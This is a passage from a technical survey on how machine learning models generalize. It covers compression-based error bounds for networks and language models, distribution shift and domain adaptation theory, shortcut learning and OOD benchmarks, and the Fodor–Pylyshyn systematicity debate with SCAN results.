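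In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy used this approach to get non-vacuous bounds for networks with random parameters that classified handwritten digits. Wilson recounts that the bounds became vacuous when noisy labels replaced the true ones. In 2022 Lotfi and colleagues showed, with 95 per cent confidence, that a network with millions of parameters would misclassify at most 16.6 per cent of new CIFAR-10 images.

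Starting in 2023, Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models. A language model predicts the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, and its usual loss has no upper limit because it can give the actual next token a probability close to zero. They limited the loss by mixing a little uniform probability into every prediction, and made the models compressible by training them through a small number of adjustable values. The resulting bounds cover next-token prediction on new text from the same source as the training text.

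### What the recent bounds certify

The compressed network is usually not the one people use. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, object that the bounds for GPT-2 and LLaMA2, two families of language models, apply to modified versions and may not reflect how the originals generalize.

Bazinet and colleagues get around this by using a simple model as a stand-in for the network. They bound the stand-in's error, then use unlabelled data to bound how often the original network disagrees with it. The original network's error is at most the sum of these two bounds. Their ResNet18 had a test error of 5.84 per cent on CIFAR-10. The bound was 35 per cent with a compressed stand-in and 28 per cent with a PAC-Bayes one, at 99 per cent confidence. Older bounds based on the size of the network's weights exceeded 10²¹ per cent. The lowest bound, 17 per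 cent, came from a stand-in trained on a random subset of the images and tested on the rest, which is essentially an ordinary held-out test. The compression bounds are useful when labels are too scarce for such a test, or for understanding what makes the gap small.

Than and Phan report much tighter certificates for 30 unmodified ImageNet networks with up to 600 million parameters, such as 0.3 for a network with a validation error of 0.2. They divide the space of images into regions and add a penalty to the training error. Their computable penalty depends on how many training images fall into each region, not on the network. The ImageNet network that matched 95.2 per cent of its random labels would therefore get the same penalty and a certificate of at most 0.35, although it is wrong about 999 new images in 1,000. This means the formula can't be valid for every network trained on the data,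 so these certificates are not reliable guarantees.

Two studies from 2026 apply description length to *fine-tuning* language models, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. They leave the original model fixed and add an *adapter*, a small set of new adjustable values. Only the adapter counts towards the description length, because the original model is part of the prior.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied a method now common for teaching models to reason: the model writes answers, a program checks them, and training makes correct answers more likely. They started from Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and first trained a large adapter without regard to its size. They then trained a second adapter of 3,984 numbers to imitate the result and rounded each number to one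 of five values. For mathematics, the description came to 7,726 bits, less than a kilobyte, and the training set had 456,285 problems. The main part of the penalty is

(1 + 1/√64) × √((7,726 ln 2 + 2 ln 7,726 + ln 60) / (2 × 456,285)) ≈ 0.086.

The first factor accounts for randomness in the model's answers, with 64 answers to each sampled problem. Estimating the accuracy from a sample of 4,096 problems adds 0.022. The guaranteed accuracy is therefore about 11 points below the measured accuracy. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guarantees were 6 to 11 points below the small adapter's accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's. These guarantees apply to new problems from the same collections.

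Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, did the same for models that judge whether another model's output is safe. They adapted five such judges, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using adapters that take as little as 80 bits. On BeaverTails, a set of 300,567 labelled examples, compact adapters gave error bounds between 0.169 and 0.226. Standard adapters, which take 0.8 to 28 million bits, had vacuous bounds, yet their test error was 2.1 to 6.7 points lower, so a better bound doesn't imply a better model. The guarantees cover a single system that produces the outputs, with fixed instructions and a fixed distribution of prompts, and must be recalculated if any of these changes.

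The same method can bound the error of a prompt. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) used a language model's probabilities as the prior over prompts for detecting hate speech. The prompt "Is this hate speech?" had a probability of about 1 in 36 million, or 25 bits. With at most 160 examples, the bound on its error was 0.468, while its measured error was 0.112. The bound applies to new comments from the same dataset and is only slightly below the 0.5 error expected from random guessing.

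Because the bounds treat the original model as part of the prior, they show that fine-tuning added little overfitting but don't explain why the original model was good. For the same reason, they hold only if the original model doesn't depend on the examples used to compute them, as Lamb and colleagues state. That condition would fail if those examples were in the pretraining data, which is a real possibility with public collections of mathematics problems.

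Like the classical bounds, none of these extends to a new kind of task: a bound for held-out mathematics problems does not apply to database queries. Zhu and colleagues can also give a guarantee for another domain, but only with labelled examples from it. The description length then drops out of the formula, leaving an ordinary test-set bound. Even within one domain, the bound depends on what counts as an independent example, as with the photographs of patients. Zhu and colleagues' 2.5 million database queries concern 16,583 databases. The main penalty is about 4 points for new queries to the same databases, but about 46 points for queries to new databases, because the independent examples are then the databases themselves.

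### Whether simplicity explains generalization

Wilson concludes from such bounds that deep learning is not mysterious in this respect. On this view, a learner needs a flexible hypothesis class and a mild preference for simple models, which Wilson calls a *soft inductive bias*. Wilson's example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the power of x. If the data lie on a straight line, the perfect fit with the smallest penalty is that line. If the data are pure noise, the polynomial uses its high powers to fit the noise. It can therefore memorize noise and still generalize from structured data, like the networks of Zhang and colleagues. Wilson also uses a Gaussian process, an older statistical method, to reproduce their results for partly wrong labels.

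Nobody deliberately designed neural networks' preference for simplicity. Wilson argues that extra parameters strengthen it, because parameter settings that fit the data and compress well come to fill a larger share of all possible settings. Wilson cites Goldblum and colleagues, who found that large networks tend towards models with short descriptions and that real data tend to have short descriptions too. Wilson says it is an open question why this tendency is stronger in larger networks.

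Sterkenburg and colleagues dispute that a preference for simple models explains generalization. Classical theory links a small gap between training and test error to the simplicity of a class of models, meaning that the class can fit few patterns, without assuming that the world is simple. The newer accounts rely on the simplicity of an individual model. But the length of a model's description depends on the language used, and changing the language can make a long description short. They argue that calling the preference "Occam's razor" makes a substantive assumption about the data look like a familiar principle of method.

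They argue that the compression bound doesn't answer them, even though it is a theorem about individual models, because it depends on the choice of prior. A simple construction supports this. If we draw a million functions at random before seeing any data and number them, each has a description of 20 bits. The bound then holds for all of them, although nearly all are highly irregular. The theorem requires only that a function be on a short list written in advance, and doesn't establish whether any function on that list fits real photographs.

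The bounds are still valid as certificates despite this objection, because the compressed size of a particular network is measured, and its bound otherwise requires only independent examples from one distribution and a prior fixed beforehand. But they don't fully explain generalization, because they don't show why networks that fit real data have short descriptions under the priors researchers use. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several possible answers without endorsing one. One is that the world itself is simple, though they doubt that such a general claim explains much. Another is that people collect and label data in ways that leave simple patterns to find, in which case the explanation would differ between fields.

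## Generalization when the test data come from a different distribution

The guarantees for large networks, like the classical ones, apply only when the test data come from the training distribution. In practice they often don't, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or a company gives its spam filter to users whose email looks different. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the distribution of the training data (the *source*) and that of the test data (the *target*). Examples from the target are *out-of-distribution* (OOD) relative to the source. How well a learner can still perform on the target depends on what has changed.

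### Kinds of shift

Suppose a clinic trains a model to predict whether a patient has flu (y) from the patient's age and symptoms (x).

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each answer given the input stays the same. For example, a clinic starts to see mostly older patients, but a patient of a given age with given symptoms is as likely to have flu as before.

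In *label shift*, the frequency of each answer changes, but the distribution of inputs for each answer stays the same. Suppose 10 per cent of patients have flu in autumn and 40 per cent in winter. In both seasons, 90 per cent of patients with flu cough, as do 30 per cent of the others. The probability that a coughing patient has flu is then 25 per cent in autumn and 67 per cent in winter. A model that learned in autumn to answer "no flu" for a cough will be wrong about most coughing patients in winter.

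The rule can also change, which researchers call *concept shift* or *posterior drift*. A new strain of flu might cause a rash that used to indicate a different illness. In the addition example, six-digit sums are a covariate shift, while the notation test changes the rule because the same digit strings now stand for other numbers. *Adaptation Based on Generalized Discrepancy* notes that real cases usually combine a change in the inputs with a change in the rule.

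### Reweighting

If only the inputs have changed, the old data can still serve. *Reweighting* multiplies the loss on each training example by

w(x) = P_target(x) / P_source(x),

which is how many times more common that input is in the target. The average weighted loss on source data then has the target risk as its expected value.

Suppose 80 per cent of the training patients are under 60, but only 30 per cent of patients at a new clinic are. The model is wrong about 5 per cent of younger patients and 20 per cent of older ones, so its risk is 8 per cent at the old clinic and 15.5 per cent at the new one. The weights are 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 for younger patients and 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 for older ones. The weighted error on the old data is 0.8 × 0.375 × 5 + 0.2 × 3.5 × 20 = 15.5 per cent, which matches the risk at the new clinic. Training on the weighted loss also makes mistakes on older patients count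 more. Under label shift, the same correction works with weights for answers. In the flu example, each autumn patient with flu gets a weight of 4 and each of the others a weight of 2/3.

In *Advanced Machine Learning*, Mohri requires the labelling rule to be the same in both distributions for this kind of correction. Reweighting also requires that every input that can occur in the target can occur in the source. If the training data include nobody over 60, the weight for older patients is 0.7 divided by 0, and there is no example to apply it to. Likewise, reweighting three-digit sums cannot produce a six-digit one. Having very few examples is nearly as bad. If 10 of 10,000 training patients are over 60, each of them gets a weight of 700, and those ten people carry 70 per cent of the total weight in the estimate.

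### A bound on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that requires neither full coverage nor an unchanged rule. A *domain* in their sense is a distribution of inputs together with a rule for labelling them. For yes-or-no classification and every model h in the hypothesis class H,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + d/2 + λ.

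The divergence d measures how differently the models in H can behave in the two domains. Two models may disagree on a larger share of inputs in one domain than in the other, and d is twice the largest such difference over all pairs of models in H, so it lies between 0 and 2. The last term, λ, is the sum of the source and target errors of the best joint model, which is the model in H that makes this sum smallest.

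If a model h has a source error of 3 per cent, d is 0.4 and λ is 2 per cent, then its target error is at most 3 + 20 + 2 = 25 per cent. The same numbers can be used to follow the proof. Suppose the best joint model is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs in each domain. In the source, h is wrong on 3 per cent of inputs and the joint model on 1 per cent, so they disagree on at most 4 per cent. By the definition of d, their disagreement rate is at most 20 percentage points higher in the target, so they disagree there on at most 24 per cent of inputs. The joint model is itself wrong on 1 per cent of target inputs, so h is wrong on at most 25 per cent. Most of this bound comes from the divergence, which is determined by the pair of models in H whose disagreement rate differs most between the two domains.

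One can estimate the divergence without target labels by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. A divergence of 0.4 means that the best classifier built from the disagreements between two models in H is right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Ben-David and colleagues tried a simpler version of this method on Amazon reviews, with clothing as the target and books, DVDs, electronics and kitchenware as sources. Models trained on sources that were easier to tell apart from clothing had higher errors on clothing. For books and DVDs, however, the distance term alone was well above 1/2, so the numerical value of the bound was useless.

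Unlabelled data alone cannot determine λ, however much there is. Suppose the source and target inputs have the same distribution, so that d is 0, and a model has a source error of 3 per cent. If the labelling rule is also the same, the target error is 3 per cent. If every label is reversed in the target, the target error is 97 per cent, and λ is 1 because every model's source and target errors add up to 100 per cent. The unlabelled data are the same in both cases. As Ben-David and colleagues point out, anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a source model. They assumed λ was negligible for their reviews, since words of praise and complaint mean much the same whatever the product.

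Many later methods transformed the inputs to make source and target look alike, which lowers d, and assumed that λ was tiny. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) argues that lowering d isn't enough to keep the target error low. For example, if a transformation turns every input into the same blank, d is 0, but no model can classify blanks, so λ is large. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) describes a way to replace λ with a cross-domain error, such as how often the source's labelling rule is wrong in the target, though this error still depends on the target's labels.

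Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives a related bound with separate terms for the limited source sample, the change in inputs and the change in the rule relating inputs to outputs. More source data shrink only the first term, so they do not solve the problem of a changed distribution.

### Shortcut learning

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what makes the answer right. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of photographs in which cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand. A model trained on them may label any animal on grass a cow. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) gives other examples, including image textures, rare words and rules of thumb in medical data.

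*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) gives a formal definition that splits the input into *core* and *spurious* features. Among examples with the same answer, core features have the same distribution in source and target, while spurious features do not. For example, the shape of a cow is a core feature, and the ground under it is a spurious one. By this definition, a feature is spurious only relative to a particular pair of distributions. If all the cows in the training data stand on grass, grass is an excellent predictor of cows, and minimizing training error does not discourage a learner from using it. An ordinary test set won't reveal this shortcut, because it comes from the same distribution as the training data and grass predicts cows there too.

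Colored MNIST is a dataset made to test whether a model relies on a correlation that doesn't hold in the test data. It consists of handwritten digits in two classes, and in the training set the colour of a digit usually matches its class. Some labels are deliberately wrong, so colour predicts the label better than shape does. In the test set, the link between colour and class is reversed. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports a test accuracy of 21.1 per cent for ordinary training, far below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. Thirteen methods meant to improve generalization scored between 20 and 28 per cent, and the paper's own method scored 59.9 per cent.

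Larger and newer models also use shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two vision-language models, with 7 and 11 billion parameters, on examples where familiar shortcuts mislead. As the training data covered more kinds of shortcut, both models improved on kinds they had not trained on but got worse on ordinary images, which suggests that shortcuts had been contributing to their scores on ordinary images. *SpurAudio* (2026) found the same dependence in systems that learn to classify sounds from one or five examples. Their accuracy fell step by step as background noise became more misleading.

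Checking whether a correction has worked is also hard, because the examples that contradict a shortcut are rare in the data that contain it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that validation scores substantially overestimated how well corrected models did on test data. In all but one of its datasets, the rare groups had only two examples each, and a model can get both right by chance.

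### Benchmarks for shifted images

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested existing models on new test images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, collected by following the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the 10,000 new ImageNet images, known as ImageNetV2, and by 3 to 15 points on the 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images.

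The models ranked almost the same on the new images as on the old ones. The new ImageNet accuracy was about 1.11 times the old one minus 20.2 points, so a model with 80 per cent on the old images got about 69 per cent on the new ones, and each further point on the old test corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one. If the models had overfitted to the old test sets after a decade of tuning on them, the most recent models should have gained little on the new images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that even this small shift was enough to lower the accuracy of the classifiers.

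Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the ImageNet drop to the way the new images were selected. Recht and colleagues had matched new images to old ones by the share of annotators who accepted an image's label, but they estimated this share from only a few annotators per image. The new candidates were worse on average than the ImageNet images, so their high measured shares were more often due to chance. After Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues took new measurements and corrected for this effect, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The new images were harder than the matching had suggested, so the drop is weaker evidence that classifiers are fragile.

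Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the same regularity much more widely. They trained more than 3,000 models and compared each model's accuracy on its training distribution with its accuracy on a shifted one, using a scale that stretches differences near 0 and 100 per cent. A straight line accounted for 99.6 per cent of the variation among 219 models on ImageNetV2, and for 98.4 per cent among 162 models on satellite images from later years. Bounds based on the distance between distributions allow a wide band of outcomes, so they don't predict such an exact pattern. The main practical lesson was that improving a model on its training distribution also improves it elsewhere, though there were already exceptions. Models that recognized tumours in tissue slides with 95 per cent accuracy ranged from about 50 per cent (chance) to 95 per cent on slides from a new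 hospital.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares eight methods designed for shifted data with ordinary training, meaning empirical risk minimization on all the training domains together. Its test suite, DomainBed, trains a model on several domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and tests it on another, such as sketches. Across seven datasets, ordinary training did as well as the best methods when all of them were tuned with equal care. On the dataset with sketches, it averaged 85.7 per cent accuracy, against 84.5 for the best earlier published result. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argue that a method is incomplete if it doesn't specify how to choose its settings without looking at the test domain.

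Ordinary training has remained hard to beat on these tests. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites a better-tuned version that outperformed all recent methods on DomainBed. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), a new method gained 2 to 4 points when the researchers kept the pretrained part of the network fixed. When they trained the whole network and tested it on photographs, the new method scored 95.0 per cent and ordinary training scored 95.1.

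The interpretation has changed. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (ICLR 2026) argues that in most of the popular datasets, the shortcuts do not shift in a way that hurts the model. If cows stand on grass in the sketches too, a model that relies on grass will do well on both tests. Ordinary training then looks robust and the two accuracies rise together, but the tests do not show what happens when the shortcut fails. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* proves that when the rule differs between domains, a method that takes account of the domain can do strictly better than ordinary training on pooled data.

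The linear relation between models' accuracy on their own distribution and their accuracy on a shifted one can also be negative. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) added wrong labels to Colored MNIST and to a set of satellite images that contained a shortcut. With enough wrong labels, the models that did better on their own distribution did worse on the shifted one. On the satellite images, the usual positive relation returned when training stopped before the models had fitted the wrong labels.

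An average over all test examples can hide such reversals. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for large subsets on which models that are more accurate on the original distribution are less accurate. They trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from several hospital systems and tested them on X-rays from another. The correlation between accuracy on the original hospitals' X-rays and accuracy on the new ones was 0.86 over all the new X-rays, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000, about three quarters of the total. Because a search for negative correlations can find some by chance, the researchers tested each subset on models not used to choose it. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the most often misclassified examples showed only a weak one. The size of the subsets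 varied by dataset, and on the dataset with sketches the largest one with a negative correlation was about 6 per cent of the images.

The linear relation therefore holds for many shifts, but it can't be relied on for a new one without labelled examples. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested algorithms that predict a model's accuracy on shifted data from unlabelled inputs, and found that they failed on datasets with strong shortcuts. This is a practical consequence of not knowing λ.

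### Whether success on one shifted test predicts success on another

Researchers often test a language model on a single shifted dataset and treat a good score as evidence that it has learned the task properly. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) examined whether that score predicts scores on other shifted datasets. They used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. They fine-tuned four OPT models (2.7 to 30 billion parameters) and three OLMo2 models (7 to 32 billion) on 32, 64 or 128 examples from either SNLI or MNLI, then tested each model on that dataset and seven others. They removed "neutral" pairs, which left two possible answers to each question, so guessing gets 50 per cent.

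The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the largest model of each family after training on 128 SNLI examples. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Test set | Content | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (training distribution) | Sentences based on image captions | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MNLI | Ten genres of speech and writing | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail | Science exam questions | 76.8 | 60.7 |
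| RTE | General inference | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| HANS | Cases where simple rules of thumb fail | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI | Questions that people wrote to fool models | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| WNLI | What a pronoun refers to | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| PAWS | Misleading paraphrases with scrambled words | 49.7 | 69.6 |

OPT 30B scores 86.0 per cent on MNLI but 49.7 per cent on PAWS, which is no better than chance, so the conclusion about how well it generalizes depends on which dataset is used. The datasets also have no fixed order of difficulty. OLMo2 32B scores about 20 points higher than OPT 30B on PAWS but 16 points lower on SciTail.

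These scores alone don't show whether the tests measure something in common, because a model that improves on its training distribution tends to improve on the other datasets too. To remove that effect, Boglioni and colleagues measured each model repeatedly during fine-tuning and fitted a curve that predicts its score on each shifted dataset from its score on the training distribution. The *residuals* are the actual scores minus the predicted ones. If at some point in training the curves predict 65 per cent on PAWS and 60 on HANS, and the model gets 68 and 56, the residuals are +3 and −4. The correlation between two datasets' residuals over the course of training is their *partial correlation*. If a single ability to generalize lay behind all the tests, we would expect these correlations to be mostly positive.

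The partial correlations between datasets followed no stable pattern. Some pairs had a strong positive correlation in one model and a negative one in another. The correlations did not grow consistently with model size, and training on MNLI instead of SNLI did not substantially change the results. OPT's scores on the shifted datasets varied widely during training, while OLMo2's were fairly steady. Boglioni and colleagues conclude that claims about generalization need to be tested on several shifted datasets.

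They name three limitations. They lacked the computing power for larger models. They don't know whether the models had seen the test sets in pretraining; their checks were mostly inconclusive but suggested that the models had not simply memorized the answers. And they studied only one task, because few others have enough shifted test sets. Some of the changes of sign may also be noise, because successive measurements from three training runs are not independent. The large differences between test sets in the table do not depend on the partial correlations, and they are enough to show that a model's result on one shifted test set is a poor guide to its results on the others.

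### What is out-of-distribution for a model trained on the web?

Sketches are a new domain for a network trained only on photographs, but it is hard to name a domain that is clearly new to a model trained on much of the web. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that tests of such models on supposedly new domains are often compromised because the pretraining data already contained those domains. Developers of many leading models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't check whether a domain is new to those models.

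One solution is to train a small model on data whose contents researchers fully know. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 25 million parameters on simple stories with practically no spelling mistakes, so that typing errors would be new to it. They then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into separate features. Nearly 30 per cent more features became active when every word contained an error than when the text was clean. They proposed using this kind of measure to detect unfamiliar input in large models too.

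After errors were put into 5 per cent of the words in a standard set of exam questions, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, fell from 66.7 to 51.0 per cent, and more of its features became active. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking-nano fell from 91.3 to 86.5 per cent. However, the web is full of typing errors, so they are not new to these models, as they were to the small model. The experiment therefore shows that the errors reduce accuracy, but not that they lie outside the training distribution.

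In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) treat objects as out-of-distribution (OOD) based on how well a model has learned that kind of object, rather than whether it has seen the kind before. They count an object as OOD if it is incidental to the scene or has an unusual form. To find such objects, they use models that score how well an image matches a caption, and look for objects in the image that get unexpectedly low scores. People then check the selection. Ten leading models did markedly worse on the resulting set of about 40,000 yes-or-no questions than on questions about ordinary images.

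This definition is practical but risks circularity. If researchers select images that some models handle badly, similar models are likely to handle them badly too, and "out-of-distribution" comes close to meaning "difficult". Raginsky and Recht similarly complain that people apply the term after the fact. Lin and colleagues offer some independent evidence, reporting that their images overlap very little with the training data of models whose data are public. But a small overlap in images doesn't show that the kinds of scene are new.

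Another option is to use test data that did not exist when the model was trained. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) compared six pretrained forecasting models with seven other methods on data from January 2026 onwards, after all the pretrained models had been released. Pretrained models ranked first in five of the seven groups of data, which ranged from air quality to exchange rates. A classical method ranked first for electricity, and for exchange rates all the methods were indistinguishable, including one that simply repeated past values.

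The largest gain was on weekly visits to Wikipedia pages, where the best pretrained model's error was 28 per cent lower than that of the best classical method. One family of pretrained models, TimesFM, had been pretrained mostly on earlier Wikipedia visits. To check whether these series simply suit pretrained models in general, Moghadasi and Ghaderi compared TimesFM with Chronos, another pretrained family, on identical series. TimesFM's average rank was better by 0.53 places on Wikipedia and by only 0.09 elsewhere. The two families also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training data, but it is consistent with TimesFM having learned how Wikipedia traffic behaves. Testing on new dates rules out memorized answers, but a model may still have trained on the same kind of data. Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore recommend holding out whole domains and stating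 which published training data each domain is absent from. If a developer keeps a model's training data secret, nobody outside the company can state whether a domain is absent from it.

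## Generalization by abstraction and by recombining known parts

Training data and test data that look different may still share an underlying structure, such as a rule or a set of parts, which measures of distribution shift leave out. A learner that has grasped this structure can succeed however different the data look. This kind of knowledge is usually called *abstraction*. *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* describes it as knowledge that captures the essential structure of the world and applies beyond the context in which it was learned.

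### Four abilities

Researchers test for several abilities of this kind, and a system can have one without the others.

*Compositional generalization* is the ability to handle new combinations of parts that each appeared in training. Suppose the training sums include 7 + 8 in the units column but never in the tens column, where 7 and 8 appear only with other digits. A learner that gets 174 + 283 right has combined a digit sum and a column it already knew.

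*Length generalization* means handling inputs or outputs longer than any seen in training, as in the six-digit test. The learner has to repeat familiar steps more times than it did in training.

*Analogy* is applying a known relation to new material. In base nine, which has only the digits 0 to 8, a column carries when it reaches nine. Someone who understands carrying in base ten can work this out because the relation between the column and the base is the same. The notation test also requires analogy, since its examples show a familiar relation in an unfamiliar form.

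*Invariance* is giving the same answer when only irrelevant features change. A model should answer 495 both to "128 + 367" and to a story that asks for the total of 128 apples and 367 pears. A model that relies on shortcuts lacks this ability.

The distance between two distributions depends on what the inputs look like, not on which rule they require, so it doesn't measure these abilities. The sum 45 + 44 is 89 in base ten but 100 in base nine, where 45 stands for forty-one, 44 for forty and 100 for eighty-one. Apart from the words that name the base, the two tasks can have identical inputs. The distributions of three-digit and six-digit sums don't overlap, because the inputs differ in length, but the method taught at school works for both.

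### The argument from systematicity

Philosophers and psychologists were arguing about whether neural networks could have such abilities long before language models existed. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn attacked *connectionism*, the view that the mind works like a network of simple connected units. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, set out the core of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

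1. Mental capacities come in families. Anyone who can understand "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" can also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". This property is *systematicity*.
2. Systematicity is no accident. No human mind understands one of these sentences and is stumped by the other, and a theory of the mind must explain why.
3. A symbolic system explains it. Such a system represents the first sentence as I(a, b, c), with separate parts for the relation and the three people. It then has everything it needs to build I(b, c, a).
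4. A connectionist network doesn't explain it. It can represent the first sentence without separate parts for Ann, Bill and Claire, so there is no reason to expect that it can also represent the second.

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Critique of Connectionism* (2023) describes how Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrated the last step. If a network represents "John loves Mary" by activating a unit for each word, the same three units also stand for "Mary loves John". Units for "John as actor" and "Mary as patient" remove the ambiguity. But "Mary as actor" and "Mary as patient" are then separate units, and only the person reading the labels can see that both are about Mary.

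*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) presents Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument as a dilemma. A network without compositional mechanisms will fail to reproduce systematicity. Networks can be built with such mechanisms, but they would then merely implement a symbolic system, and the explanation would come from the symbolic theory.

Paul Smolensky gave the best-known connectionist reply, accepting that systematicity needs explaining. He proposed representing each role (lover, loved) and each person as a list of numbers. His method multiplies every number in a role's list by every number in the list of the person who fills it, then adds up the resulting tables. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" use the same lists in different pairings, so a network that can form one can form the other. Goodale and Mascarenhas note that Smolensky agreed this took considerable ingenuity, whereas symbolic systems achieve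 systematicity with essentially no extra work.

*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports Kenneth Aizawa's conclusion that a system can build complex representations out of parts without being systematic. For example, its grammar might allow the symbol *a* only in first place. Goodale and Mascarenhas grant that this is possible but reply that such a restriction makes the grammar more complex and needs a special reason. Their reply seems right, but it weakens the argument, because symbolic theories then make systematicity the simplest case without guaranteeing it.

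Others reply that people are less systematic than the first premise requires. *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) traces this reply through 35 years of debate.

*Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) stresses that Fodor and Pylyshyn were describing mental representations, whereas experiments on networks have mostly tested behaviour. Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate the difference with an imaginary language of four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A mind could store them as a list and use all four perfectly. But if every mind of this kind has all four, the list doesn't explain why none of them has only three.

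### SCAN and its successors

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) turned the debate into a benchmark called SCAN, which contains 20,910 commands made from 13 words. They trained recurrent networks, which were then the standard networks for language, to translate the commands into actions. For example, "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP. They divided the dataset into training and test sets in several ways.

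| Commands in the test set | Best accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8 |
| All commands that require 24 or more actions (at most 22 in training) | 20.8 |
| Combinations with "turn left", which training showed only alone | 90.3 |
| Combinations with "jump", which training showed only alone | 1.2 |

The random split tests statistical generalization, for which the networks needed few examples. One trained on 4 per cent of the commands got about 93 per cent of the others right. The longer commands test length generalization, which the networks found harder partly because they stopped too early. When the researchers supplied the correct number of actions, the best network's accuracy rose from 20.8 to 60.2 per cent.

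The difference between "turn left" and "jump" comes from the training data. The action LTURN also appeared in longer sequences, for "walk left" and many other commands, whereas JUMP appeared only by itself. After training on eight combinations with "jump", a network got 38.3 per cent of the others right, and after 32 it got 88.4 per cent. One network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not the simpler "jump right and turn left".

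Lake and Baroni argue that these failures are not trivial, even though the test commands come from a different distribution, because the training and test data are quite similar when described by rules. For a learner with the rule that "x twice" means doing x two times, "jump twice" is another case of the same rule.

Bastings, Baroni and colleagues showed in *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) that SCAN doesn't always require the kind of generalization it was meant to test. They reversed the task, so that a network had to recover the command from the actions, and found that networks that succeeded on SCAN did not necessarily succeed on the reversed version. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that convolutional networks did better on SCAN but made errors that followed no rule.

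In 2023, Lake and Baroni changed the training instead of the network. They trained a small transformer on 100,000 puzzles, each with its own invented language. A puzzle might show that "dax" means a red circle and "dax fep" three red circles, and then ask for a new combination. Because the meanings changed with every puzzle, memorizing them did not help. On a language held out from training, the best network answered every question correctly when it gave its most probable answer. When it sampled answers in proportion to their probabilities, it was right 82.4 per cent of the time, close to the 80.7 per cent accuracy of 25 human participants.

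A related method lowered the error on SCAN's "jump" test from 99.27 per cent with ordinary training to 0.22 per cent. But it failed completely on SCAN's longer commands and on new sentence structures in COGS, a benchmark for translating English sentences into their logical form. Lake and Baroni concluded that their method works when a new puzzle comes from the same distribution as the training puzzles, even if its questions differ from its examples.

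Goodale and Mascarenhas found gaps even within that distribution. They gave the 2023 network 100 new questions in the held-out language, testing each with every assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 correctly under every assignment and 25 under none. On another question, with the examples in a fixed order, its accuracy was 62 per cent when the new colour was green and 16 per cent when it was yellow. The training puzzles included only rules that produce two to eight circles, and the network could not learn to repeat a circle once or nine times. A network trained without any four-circle rules could not reliably learn "repeat four times".

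Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on the new questions, so nobody knows how often people would get them wrong. But a person who can repeat something three times and five times could surely repeat it four times.

### Familiar tasks under altered rules

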